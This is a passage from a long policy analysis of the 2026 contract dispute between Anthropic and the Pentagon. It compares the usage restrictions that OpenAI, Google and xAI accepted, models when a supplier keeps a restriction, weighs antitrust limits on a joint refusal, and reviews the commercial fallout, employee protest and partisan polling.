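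The partisan label probably affected how the government punished Anthropic more than why it wanted the restrictions removed. Officials could use it to present a contract dispute as a defence of the country against the left, and so to justify penalties that a disagreement over two clauses could not. The label did not make Anthropic drop the restrictions. The company had given up most of its other limits during private talks, but the day before Trump's post it refused to give up these two, so the label cannot explain that refusal. It may have made it harder for either side to compromise afterwards.

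## What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted, and how competition acts on a refusal

Hours after Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic on February 27, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, which sounded like the two restrictions Anthropic had refused to give up. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google followed in April. Either OpenAI obtained the restrictions Anthropic wanted, which would mean the Pentagon objected to Anthropic more than to the restrictions, or it obtained weaker ones and undercut Anthropic by accepting terms that Anthropic had refused.

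The Pentagon began looking for substitutes before the break. On February 23, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its model. Officials were speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI and insisted that both accept the same standard. They admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

One person told Axios that OpenAI was "not close" to a deal at that point. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Emil Michael, and within a day they had a rough framework, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute but that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company,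 and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### The terms side by side

OpenAI published some of its clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). xAI has published nothing comparable. What is known about Google's terms comes mainly from reporting by The Information, as described in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers, including these three, "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in July for the full text of all eight agreements and complained that the Pentagon had given virtually no details.

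| Terms | What they forbid | Does the ban go beyond existing law? | Who can check? | Who controls the filters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February | Nothing known, apart from unlawful use | No known ban does | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, February 27 | Independently directing autonomous weapons, or making other high-stakes decisions, where law or policy requires a human; "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information | Apparently not | OpenAI, through its filters and security-cleared staff | OpenAI |
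| OpenAI, additions of March 2 | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data; use by defence intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Probably for bought data; yes for the agencies | As above | OpenAI |
| Google, April | Mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" go ahead without appropriate human oversight | In wording, but it may not bind the Pentagon | Unclear; perhaps only the Pentagon | Google, which must help adjust them at the government's request |
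| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, May 1 | Undisclosed, apart from unlawful use | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### OpenAI's ban on surveillance

Under the first version of OpenAI's Pentagon deal, any handling of private information had to comply with the Fourth Amendment and several named laws and orders. This left the kind of gap Anthropic had warned about. Government agencies may lawfully buy information about Americans from data brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out in Nolan's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

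Purchased data about Americans was reportedly also the last obstacle to an agreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic. On the morning of February 27, Hegseth's team was ready to drop phrases such as "as appropriate" from its promises but still wanted to analyse bulk data about Americans, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting in The Atlantic. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted a binding guarantee that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. The Pentagon refused.

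Three days later, the Pentagon and OpenAI agreed on new wording that explicitly mentions commercial personal data, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which reported that they had not yet formally signed it. The first sentence of the wording says that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon says it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through buying or using commercial personal data. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the change "a significant improvement", according to Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026).

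The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" in OpenAI's agreement could mean that the agreement itself prohibits certain uses and the law supports the prohibition, or that it prohibits those uses only where the law already does. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, thinks the second reading fits better, because the agreement permits all lawful purposes and leaves the Pentagon to interpret the law.

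However, the second sentence supports OpenAI's reading. It mentions data that the government may legally buy, which would serve little purpose if the ban covered only illegal surveillance, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. So OpenAI probably won a restriction that goes beyond existing law, at least on paper.

The word "intentionally" may greatly weaken the restriction, and EFF called such qualifiers "weasel words". US agencies have long described their collection of Americans' data as incidental to the surveillance of foreigners. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were Americans, the military would have collected data on nearly a million Americans,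 arguably without deliberately tracking any.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for some qualifier, since a flat ban could stop it from analysing a foreign data set that happened to include a few Americans. Tillipman's suggestions would address this more precisely. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or set rules for handling them.

It is also unclear whether searching data counts as surveillance. The government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting information, according to Laperruque, so it may not count searches of information it already holds. OpenAI's additions mention the "use" of commercial data, but the published text doesn't define surveillance, tracking or monitoring. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens as surveillance, according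 to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Carson is not neutral, because Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had agreed to keep the NSA and other defence intelligence agencies from using its models without a new agreement. This is a real restriction if it is in the contract, but Carson doubted that it was. Laperruque asked whether another part of the Pentagon could run tasks for those agencies. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards, so OpenAI may not intend the exclusion to last.

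### Autonomous weapons and future changes in the law

OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than its clause on surveillance. It bars the Pentagon from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where the law, regulations or the department's own policy call for human control. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon decides that a weapon needs no further human control, the clause no longer applies to that weapon. Anthropic wanted to forbid such uses until the technology was reliable, regardless of Pentagon policy.

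Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, also criticised the word "direct". She thought it allowed OpenAI's models to be part of an autonomous weapon system as long as they didn't make the final decision.

OpenAI says a later relaxation of the relevant laws and policies would not loosen its contract's terms, because the contract refers to them "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not achieve this, because "applicable law" normally means the law at the time someone acts.

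Howard and Versweyveld cite *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. During a banking crisis, regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress later withdrew it. The institutions' contracts required them to comply with applicable statutes. According to Howard and Versweyveld, the court read this to include future statutes. The institutions could be entitled to damages for a broken promise, but they could not keep the old law in force.

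A government department can promise not to use a product for something that remains legal, as the Pentagon did when it accepted Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI could have kept the standards it cared about, even if the law changed, by copying them into the contract as promises of this kind. It did cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which gives some support to OpenAI's reading of the contract. But Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence citing it only describes the directive and doesn't make it part of the contract. Even the 2023 version allows autonomous weapons that meet its requirements.

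### Cloud hosting and OpenAI's own filters

OpenAI relies on technical limits as well as the contract. It runs its models in the cloud and doesn't give the Pentagon copies to install elsewhere. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around a model. These include classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers by type and can flag prohibited ones. Security-cleared OpenAI staff are also involved. Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude Gov.

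If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more power to enforce its restrictions than Anthropic had. Tillipman, who criticises much of the agreement, thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection, because it could stop a forbidden use as it happens. A contractor's usual remedies come months or years later. OpenAI could also terminate the contract after a breach, but the Pentagon would already have done what the contract prohibited.

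Cloud hosting is a less convincing safeguard against autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that these weapons need "edge deployment", which means running the model on or near the weapon. Anthropic had considered a cloud-only arrangement and rejected it, because drones can connect to distant data centres and the Pentagon is moving cloud computing closer to the battlefield. A model in Virginia could still help choose targets abroad. Cloud-only hosting probably rules out weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams their communications. It does little against surveillance, because location records can be analysed in a data centre. Protection against surveillance depends on whether the filters can detect what the user is doing.

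OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI controls the filters. It is unclear from the published clauses which takes priority if a filter blocks a lawful request. In January, Hegseth had told officials to use models free of policy constraints on lawful military applications. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." By his account, OpenAI's technical limits depend partly on the quality of its product and on what rivals offer.

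The Pentagon seems to have asked OpenAI for fewer refusals before the agreement. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document shows that both sides accepted a version with the same number on February 6. A government lawyer confirmed that the document with this phrase was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI had the phrase removed.

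Even if only in a draft, the Pentagon was asking for looser technical limits from a company it wasn't attacking as woke. This is further evidence that the demand came from a general policy towards suppliers.

The contract documents don't show how well OpenAI can monitor the Pentagon. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment. The documents released for xAI and Google have no such section, but as of September the government had not released the documents on their classified work.

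OpenAI's terms seem inconsistent with one of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic. Michael had worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working during an operation, but OpenAI's filters give it a more direct way to do that than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may have accepted this because OpenAI tied its restrictions to laws that the government interprets, and so did not claim a say over lawful operations. It may also have trusted OpenAI more, or needed a replacement quickly. New York Times sources said that Michael favoured Altman, who had been courting the Trump administration. A Pentagon official told Axios that Anthropic had refused a reasonable discussion because of "personal vendettas". Political and personal hostility probably made some difference, but the contracts also differed in substance.

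### Google's terms and the drone contest

Google amended its Pentagon contract in late April to allow its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for autonomous weapons, or for mass surveillance at home, unless people oversee and control it in an "appropriate" way. This clause explicitly covers target selection, so it is broader in that respect than OpenAI's, which covers only AI directing weapons independently.

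It is weaker in most other respects. "Should not" reads more like advice than a prohibition, and the reported terms don't define "appropriate". The reference to human oversight may also apply to surveillance, which would allow the Pentagon to carry out mass surveillance as long as people supervised it properly. The contract also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

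Unlike OpenAI, Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The Next Web reports that Google cannot see what the Pentagon does on networks cut off from the public internet. Google has said it provides access partly through its own infrastructure, so it is unclear how far Google can check what the Pentagon does. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

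Google described its terms as standard in the industry and a responsible way to support national security. It signed despite a letter of protest from hundreds of employees. Fortune (2026) notes that Google could point to rivals that had already accepted similar terms and argue that refusing would carry legal and business risks. Google could make neither argument in 2018, when it pledged not to build weapons. But it had already deleted that pledge in 2025, so it may have accepted looser terms than OpenAI because it already wanted fewer restrictions.

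Google still withdrew from one military project. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop technology that would let commanders steer drone swarms by voice, but on February 11 it told the government that it was leaving. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports. The withdrawal became public on the same day as the classified agreement.

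Google apparently saw a difference between building controls for weapons and selling a general-purpose model to a customer that might use it for similar work. It left the contest without drawing an attack like the one on Anthropic. This suggests a company could still decline a particular project if it did so quietly and did not ask the Pentagon to accept a restriction. The Pentagon also had less reason to object, because leaving a contest doesn't interrupt a service the military already relies on.

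### More suppliers and more pressure

After the May agreements, Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". This is a sound military argument whatever one thinks of Anthropic. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that having several models would also help staff compare the models' answers and learn that they don't all work the same way.

Officials also hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. However, not all eight suppliers were replacements for Claude. Oracle mainly supplies computing infrastructure, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had permission to operate on the classified networks yet.

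When a buyer has even a few substitutes, a supplier that refuses is more likely to lose the contract, and the buyer gives up less by punishing it.

### When would a supplier keep its restriction?

A small model can illustrate how competition and punishment work together. Its numbers are invented and could stand for millions of dollars. Let *R* be the benefit a supplier gets from keeping a restriction, such as customers' trust, *V* the value of the contract it loses, *q* the chance of punishment and *P* the cost of that punishment. The supplier keeps its restriction when

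*R* ≥ *V* + *qP*.

Suppose *V* is 200 and *P* is 300.

| Situation | Benefit of holding | Expected cost of holding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment is unlikely (*q* = 0.1) | 250 | 200 + 30 = 230 | Holds |
| Punishment is likely (*q* = 0.5) | 250 | 200 + 150 = 350 | Yields |
| Punishment is likely, but outside support grows | 400 | 200 + 150 = 350 | Holds |
| Punishment is likely, but every supplier holds | 250 | 40 + 150 = 190 | Holds |

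With a benefit of 250, the supplier drops the restriction once the chance of punishment exceeds one in six. It would have kept the restriction if it stood to lose only the contract.

In the last row, the buyer has no alternative supplier and is assumed to have an 80 percent chance of accepting the restriction. Each supplier then has only a 20 percent chance of losing the contract, for an expected loss of 40. The calculation is cautious because it keeps the chance of punishment at one half even if the buyer accepts. If the buyer punished suppliers only after rejecting the restriction, the expected cost would fall to 0.2 × 350 = 70.

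A party label could raise both *q* and *P*, but it could also raise *R* if the government's opponents rewarded the company. Whether the label weakens a restriction depends on which effect is larger.

In the model, a supplier either keeps a restriction or drops it, but OpenAI reworded its contractual limits and relied more on technical ones. The model also assumes that a large enough loss outweighs conviction, although some executives may refuse a use they consider wrong almost regardless of the loss. The model leaves out future contracts, the chance that a court will cancel the punishment, and the possibility that a company misjudges the threat.

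The benefit of holding may also depend on what rivals do. A company that is the only one to keep a restriction can attract customers who care about it, but it loses that advantage if every supplier keeps the restriction too. If *R* fell from 250 to 180 when all suppliers held, even the joint refusal in the table would fail, because it costs each supplier 190.

### Would antitrust law allow a joint refusal?

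Jonathan Iwry, of the Accountable AI Lab at the Wharton School, told Nolan that AI companies could have "closed ranks" against the Pentagon but instead let the administration "play them off against one another". Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Amodei's concerns, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), so a common position was conceivable.

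However, an explicit agreement to refuse the Pentagon's terms would have been legally dangerous. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Singh, writing in ProMarket about a security consortium led by Anthropic, notes that the law covers group boycotts and that a joint refusal to deal can be illegal per se, meaning a court would condemn it without weighing its benefits.

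Such an agreement can be illegal even if its purpose is good. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that the Supreme Court has treated protecting competition as a "basic policy" decision by Congress. In 1978 the court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city government paid them more.

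AI companies could argue that they were not asking for more money and that their refusal was a political protest. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. But the companies would be competitors agreeing not to compete on a term that an important customer cared about, and each might benefit commercially. It is uncertain which precedent a court would find closer.

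Each company may refuse on its own and explain its reasons publicly, as long as the companies don't agree on a common response. They can also lobby Congress together for a law that applies to all of them. OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer everyone the same terms did not require rivals to refuse anything.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed collaboration. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, Singh notes, but they don't rule out later enforcement. The companies would also have been asking one part of the Trump administration to approve a refusal aimed at another. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began consulting on new guidance for collaboration between competitors.

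*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that legal uncertainty can discourage even permitted cooperation, and proposes clearer guidance and legal protection for joint safety work. Anthropic asked regulators for such guidance in 2024. But legal permission to cooperate would not have been enough to produce a united front in February 2026, because xAI had accepted "all lawful use" before Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum.

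## Who bore the cost and who gave support: customers, staff and voters in 2026

No other major supplier joined Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic bore the cost alone. It lost a contract worth at most $200 million, and its forecast loss if every penalty stood was several billion dollars in a single year.

### What Anthropic lost and what it feared losing

The Pentagon's cancellation of the July 2025 agreement was the most direct loss. The two-year agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year.

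Civilian agencies followed within days. On February 27 the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on its AI platform. The agency said it stood with the president in "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". By the end of the following week the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off Claude, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders. Many of these agencies acted on Trump's post before Hegseth signed the formal designation.

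The damage also reached private customers. The table separates losses that had happened from those Anthropic expected.

| Item | Size | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | The award's ceiling, not revenue |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for work for the Food and Drug Administration | The partner's whole contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year | Sworn statement about a loss that happened |
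| Worried business customers | More than 100 inquiries | Sworn statement, but an inquiry is not a lost sale |
| Revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | A fall of 50 to 100 percent | Sworn forecast |
| Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | A fall of "multiple billions of dollars" | Sworn forecast |

None of these figures comes from audited accounts. Lying in a sworn statement is punishable, but an honest forecast can still be wrong, and Anthropic had a reason to stress the harm because it was asking a court to stop it. The forecasts also assumed that all the penalties would stay in force, but the court suspended most of them on March 26, so nobody found out whether the forecasts were right.

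The forecasts still matter for durability because a company decides whether to keep a restriction before it knows what the courts will do. A rival watching the dispute in early March would have seen a possible loss at least ten times the value of the contract. Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that Anthropic's own investors were uneasy and that some held opposite views of the standoff.

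### Contractors interpret the ban

In a post, Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The formal notice was narrower and, according to Amodei, covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts.

*Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported different responses from two large companies. Lockheed Martin said it would "follow the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look to other suppliers. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier. Microsoft's lawyers studied the rule and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

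Their main customers are enough to explain why Lockheed Martin and Microsoft responded differently, whether or not either company thought Anthropic was left-wing. Lockheed Martin sells mostly to the US government and had little to gain from testing how far Hegseth's order went. Microsoft earns most of its money elsewhere, so it had a reason to read the order closely.

Smaller contractors had a harder problem, which four trade associations described to the appeals court in Washington. Their brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), explains that nearly all government contracts contain a clause enforcing designations under the 2018 law, and that the clause covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract. A firm that had used Claude to help write software for the government therefore had to work out whether it must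 rebuild that software. The associations said their members had spent weeks interpreting social media posts and changing official statements.

This kind of uncertainty makes a refusal more costly even if the government does nothing more. A cautious contractor may drop a supplier it could legally have kept, because replacing the supplier costs less than finding out what the rule means.

### New customers, and how much they could replace

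Anthropic gained consumer users while it was losing contracts. O'Brien and Toropin report that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, by Anthropic's count. Claude passed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. O'Brien and Toropin attribute the surge to people who sided with Anthropic's moral stance, though a week of front-page publicity probably also brought in some who were just curious.

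If a paying subscriber brings in $20 a month, or $240 a year, Anthropic would need about 417,000 new subscribers to replace $100 million a year from the Pentagon. That is roughly 6 percent of the seven million people who would have signed up that week if a million joined each day. Replacing a loss of $2 billion would take about 8.3 million subscribers, more than the week's total. The surge could plausibly have made up for the lost contract, but not for the losses Anthropic forecast. This rough calculation ignores the cost of running the model for the new users, most of whom may never have paid.

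After OpenAI accepted the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT in protest, some employees objected openly and at least one senior employee resigned, according to Nolan. OpenAI then renegotiated the deal's surveillance terms. Public support for Anthropic's refusal may therefore have strengthened a restriction at OpenAI, even though it did not win back Anthropic's contract.

By May, Fortune was reporting that Anthropic had grown so fast that it was renting Elon Musk's data centre to cope. Musk had promoted his own chatbot as an alternative to "woke AI", but that label did not prevent the deal. Anthropic's growth shows that the company could survive its refusal, but not that the refusal was profitable, because the growth had many possible causes, including the quality of its models.

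### The government still wanted Mythos

On April 7, less than six weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available externally, and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, in talks that the district court described in its order as "productive and constructive".

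News reports in the court record from around that time said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

Hypocrisy isn't the only possible explanation. The March injunction had suspended Trump's order, so civilian agencies could use Anthropic's products again. An official might also reasonably trust a model to look for flaws in software, where experts can check its findings, but not to support troops in battle. The government gave the court no evidence for this or any other explanation.

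Mythos helped Anthropic more than it helped the two restrictions. The government needed, or at least acted as if it needed, something that only Anthropic could offer at the time, which made it harder to cut ties with the company completely. But defending computer networks involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons, so officials could use Mythos without accepting either restriction. Anthropic also provided some of this help to national security customers for free, so the renewed cooperation did not directly replace its lost revenue.

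### What employees could achieve

Google's staff had forced the company out of Project Maven in 2018, and some of them tried again when news of its classified Pentagon agreement leaked in April 2026. Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the agreement, and a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached about 1,000. Google kept the agreement and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

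The number of signatures was small for a company with well over 100,000 employees, and smaller than in 2018, when thousands signed. Secrecy probably contributed. The researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. By May the researcher mainly hoped that employees could persuade Google to be more open about such work, which is a much weaker demand than cancellation.

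Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence was disappointed that Google's agreement had attracted less debate than OpenAI's, even though Google's terms looked weaker. OpenAI signed hours after Trump attacked Anthropic, when customers were paying attention and could easily switch to another chatbot. Google signed two months later. Employees seem to have more influence when customers are angry too, and the customers' anger faded quickly.

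Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in court. They warned in a brief that the government's penalties would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. The district court cited the brief when it considered whether the penalties would discourage others from speaking, though the brief changed no company's terms.

### Support from outside the company

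Anthropic had supporters in both parties. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told O'Brien and Toropin that the designation looked like "massive overreach" and would make it harder for the military to buy the best technology. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator, called it "a dangerous misuse" of a power that Congress had meant for technology controlled by adversaries.

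A group of former defence and national security officials made a similar complaint in a letter to members of Congress. The group included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and retired leaders of the Air Force, Army and Navy. They argued that using the law against an American company because it kept its safeguards was a "category error", since the law exists to keep out suppliers that answer to Beijing or Moscow. But former officials risk little by saying this, because they no longer need the administration's approval to do their jobs.

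The trade associations' support is more surprising, because their members include AI developers that could have gained from Anthropic's exclusion. If fear of the party label had been the main influence on the industry, the associations would have had good reason to stay silent. They may have spoken up because they feared for their own members. They argued that companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk if an agency can turn a disagreement over contract terms into a finding about national security.

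An association's brief also lets companies object without attracting attention individually, and it is legally much safer than a joint refusal to sell. But the associations defended Anthropic's right to fair treatment, not its restrictions, so a company could agree with all of the TechNet brief and still accept "any lawful use".

### Which side did voters take?

Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for the technology think tank ITIF on February 25, one day after Hegseth's ultimatum and two days before Trump called Anthropic woke (*Flash Survey*, 2026). Among Republicans who knew about the dispute, 44 percent thought penalising Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39 percent thought it was government overreach. Sampling error alone could account for that gap. Among Democrats who knew about the dispute, 57 percent called it overreach.

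Two weeks later, Republicans were no longer divided. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a poll of 1,541 registered voters, conducted from March 8 to 12. The firm told respondents that Anthropic's rules limit military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 percent to 14, while Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78 to 4 and independents by 60 to 17. Change Research concludes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", which overstates the company's support among Republicans.

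The government's lead among Republicans rose from 5 points to 48. We would expect this if Trump's supporters had learned from his post which side to take, but there were other differences between the polls. The United States had gone to war with Iran in the meantime. Morning Consult's figures cover only adults who knew about the dispute, while Change Research asked registered voters whether or not they had heard of it. The questions also measured different things, since people may dislike a penalty and still prefer Hegseth to a technology company. Change Research also gave its respondents a separate party cue by naming Hegseth.

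Another poll suggests that the name affected people's answers. From March 6 to 8, a week after Trump's post, Data for Progress questioned 1,251 likely voters for Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes warrantless surveillance. The group's *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Republicans thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. By the group's description, the question mentioned neither Hegseth nor Anthropic. Some Republicans apparently took Hegseth's side while opposing one of the powers in dispute. However, the sponsor campaigns on this issue, and asking about "forcing" a company to help analyse "citizens' personal data" is not neutral.

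The Change Research poll contains a similar clue. Before describing the dispute, the firm asked what should happen when a company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. Only 17 percent of voters said the military should be able to use it anyway, but after the dispute was described, 31 percent sided with Hegseth. Part of the increase probably came from some of the 23 percent who had chosen a compromise in the first question, since the second didn't offer one.

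Republicans who sided with Hegseth also had nonpartisan reasons. Trump voters who left comments often said that a company that takes a defence contract should let the government use its product freely. One compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids people to use its forks right-handed. The Pentagon made the same argument about control, and it could apply just as easily to a conservative company.

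Unlike Cohen in his welfare experiments, these pollsters didn't randomly vary the party cue, so their results are consistent with the cue having a strong effect but can't be used to measure it.

### Where the parties agree and where they don't

Two more polls, both from late March, included questions about military AI that didn't mention Anthropic. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,397 adults, and Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters. The table lists them alongside the earlier polls.

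| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 81% | 81% | Morning Consult |
| A human should make the final decision on a strike that could kill | At least 90% | At least 90% | Fox News |
| Companies have a responsibility to limit uses, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% | Morning Consult |
| AI mass surveillance is too dangerous and violates privacy | 63% | 45% | Morning Consult |
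| Oppose military use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes" | 60% | 23% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Oppose military use of AI to select targets | 72% | 27% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Oppose emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 57% | 29% | Morning Consult |
| Side with Anthropic against Hegseth | 78% | 14% | Change Research |

The parties agree on the principle behind Anthropic's weapons restriction but disagree about many of its applications. A Republican can want AI to select targets and still want a human to make the final decision, since a person could approve each strike. Anthropic's restriction covered fully autonomous weapons, which is closer to what the parties agree on, but in the public argument many people may have taken it for a refusal to help the military choose targets at all.

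Wording matters even more for surveillance. Among Republicans, 45 percent called AI mass surveillance too dangerous and 40 percent called it necessary. But when Quinnipiac asked about surveillance "for security purposes", they supported it by 61 percent to 23. The first wording suggests the government watching citizens, while the second could mean watching an enemy. An official who can persuade Republicans that a restriction is about the second kind of surveillance has largely won the argument with them.

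The label can't have caused all of this. Two days before Trump's post, Republicans already favoured emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, by 54 percent to 29. Hegseth had been criticising such companies for weeks by then, but only 12 percent of adults had heard a lot about the dispute. Many Republicans probably gave the military the benefit of the doubt without a cue from anyone. Loyalty to Trump may have added to their support. Fox News found that 58 percent of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement were comfortable with autonomous weapons, compared with 40 percent of other Republicans. The gap could also exist because his movement attracts more hawkish people.

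### A widening gap on AI in general

Partisan differences over AI grew during 2026, mainly because liberals became more worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 percent to 44 percent.

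Democrats and Republicans diverged over a shorter period on the pace of AI development. Around the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In late September, AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults put the figures at 76 percent and 54 percent. Part of that change may reflect differences in the two pollsters' questions and methods. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, found a partisan gap too, with 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

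A simple explanation is that people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. By then Trump, who was enthusiastic about AI, was in charge of regulating it. If so, a Democratic president who embraced AI could reverse the pattern again.

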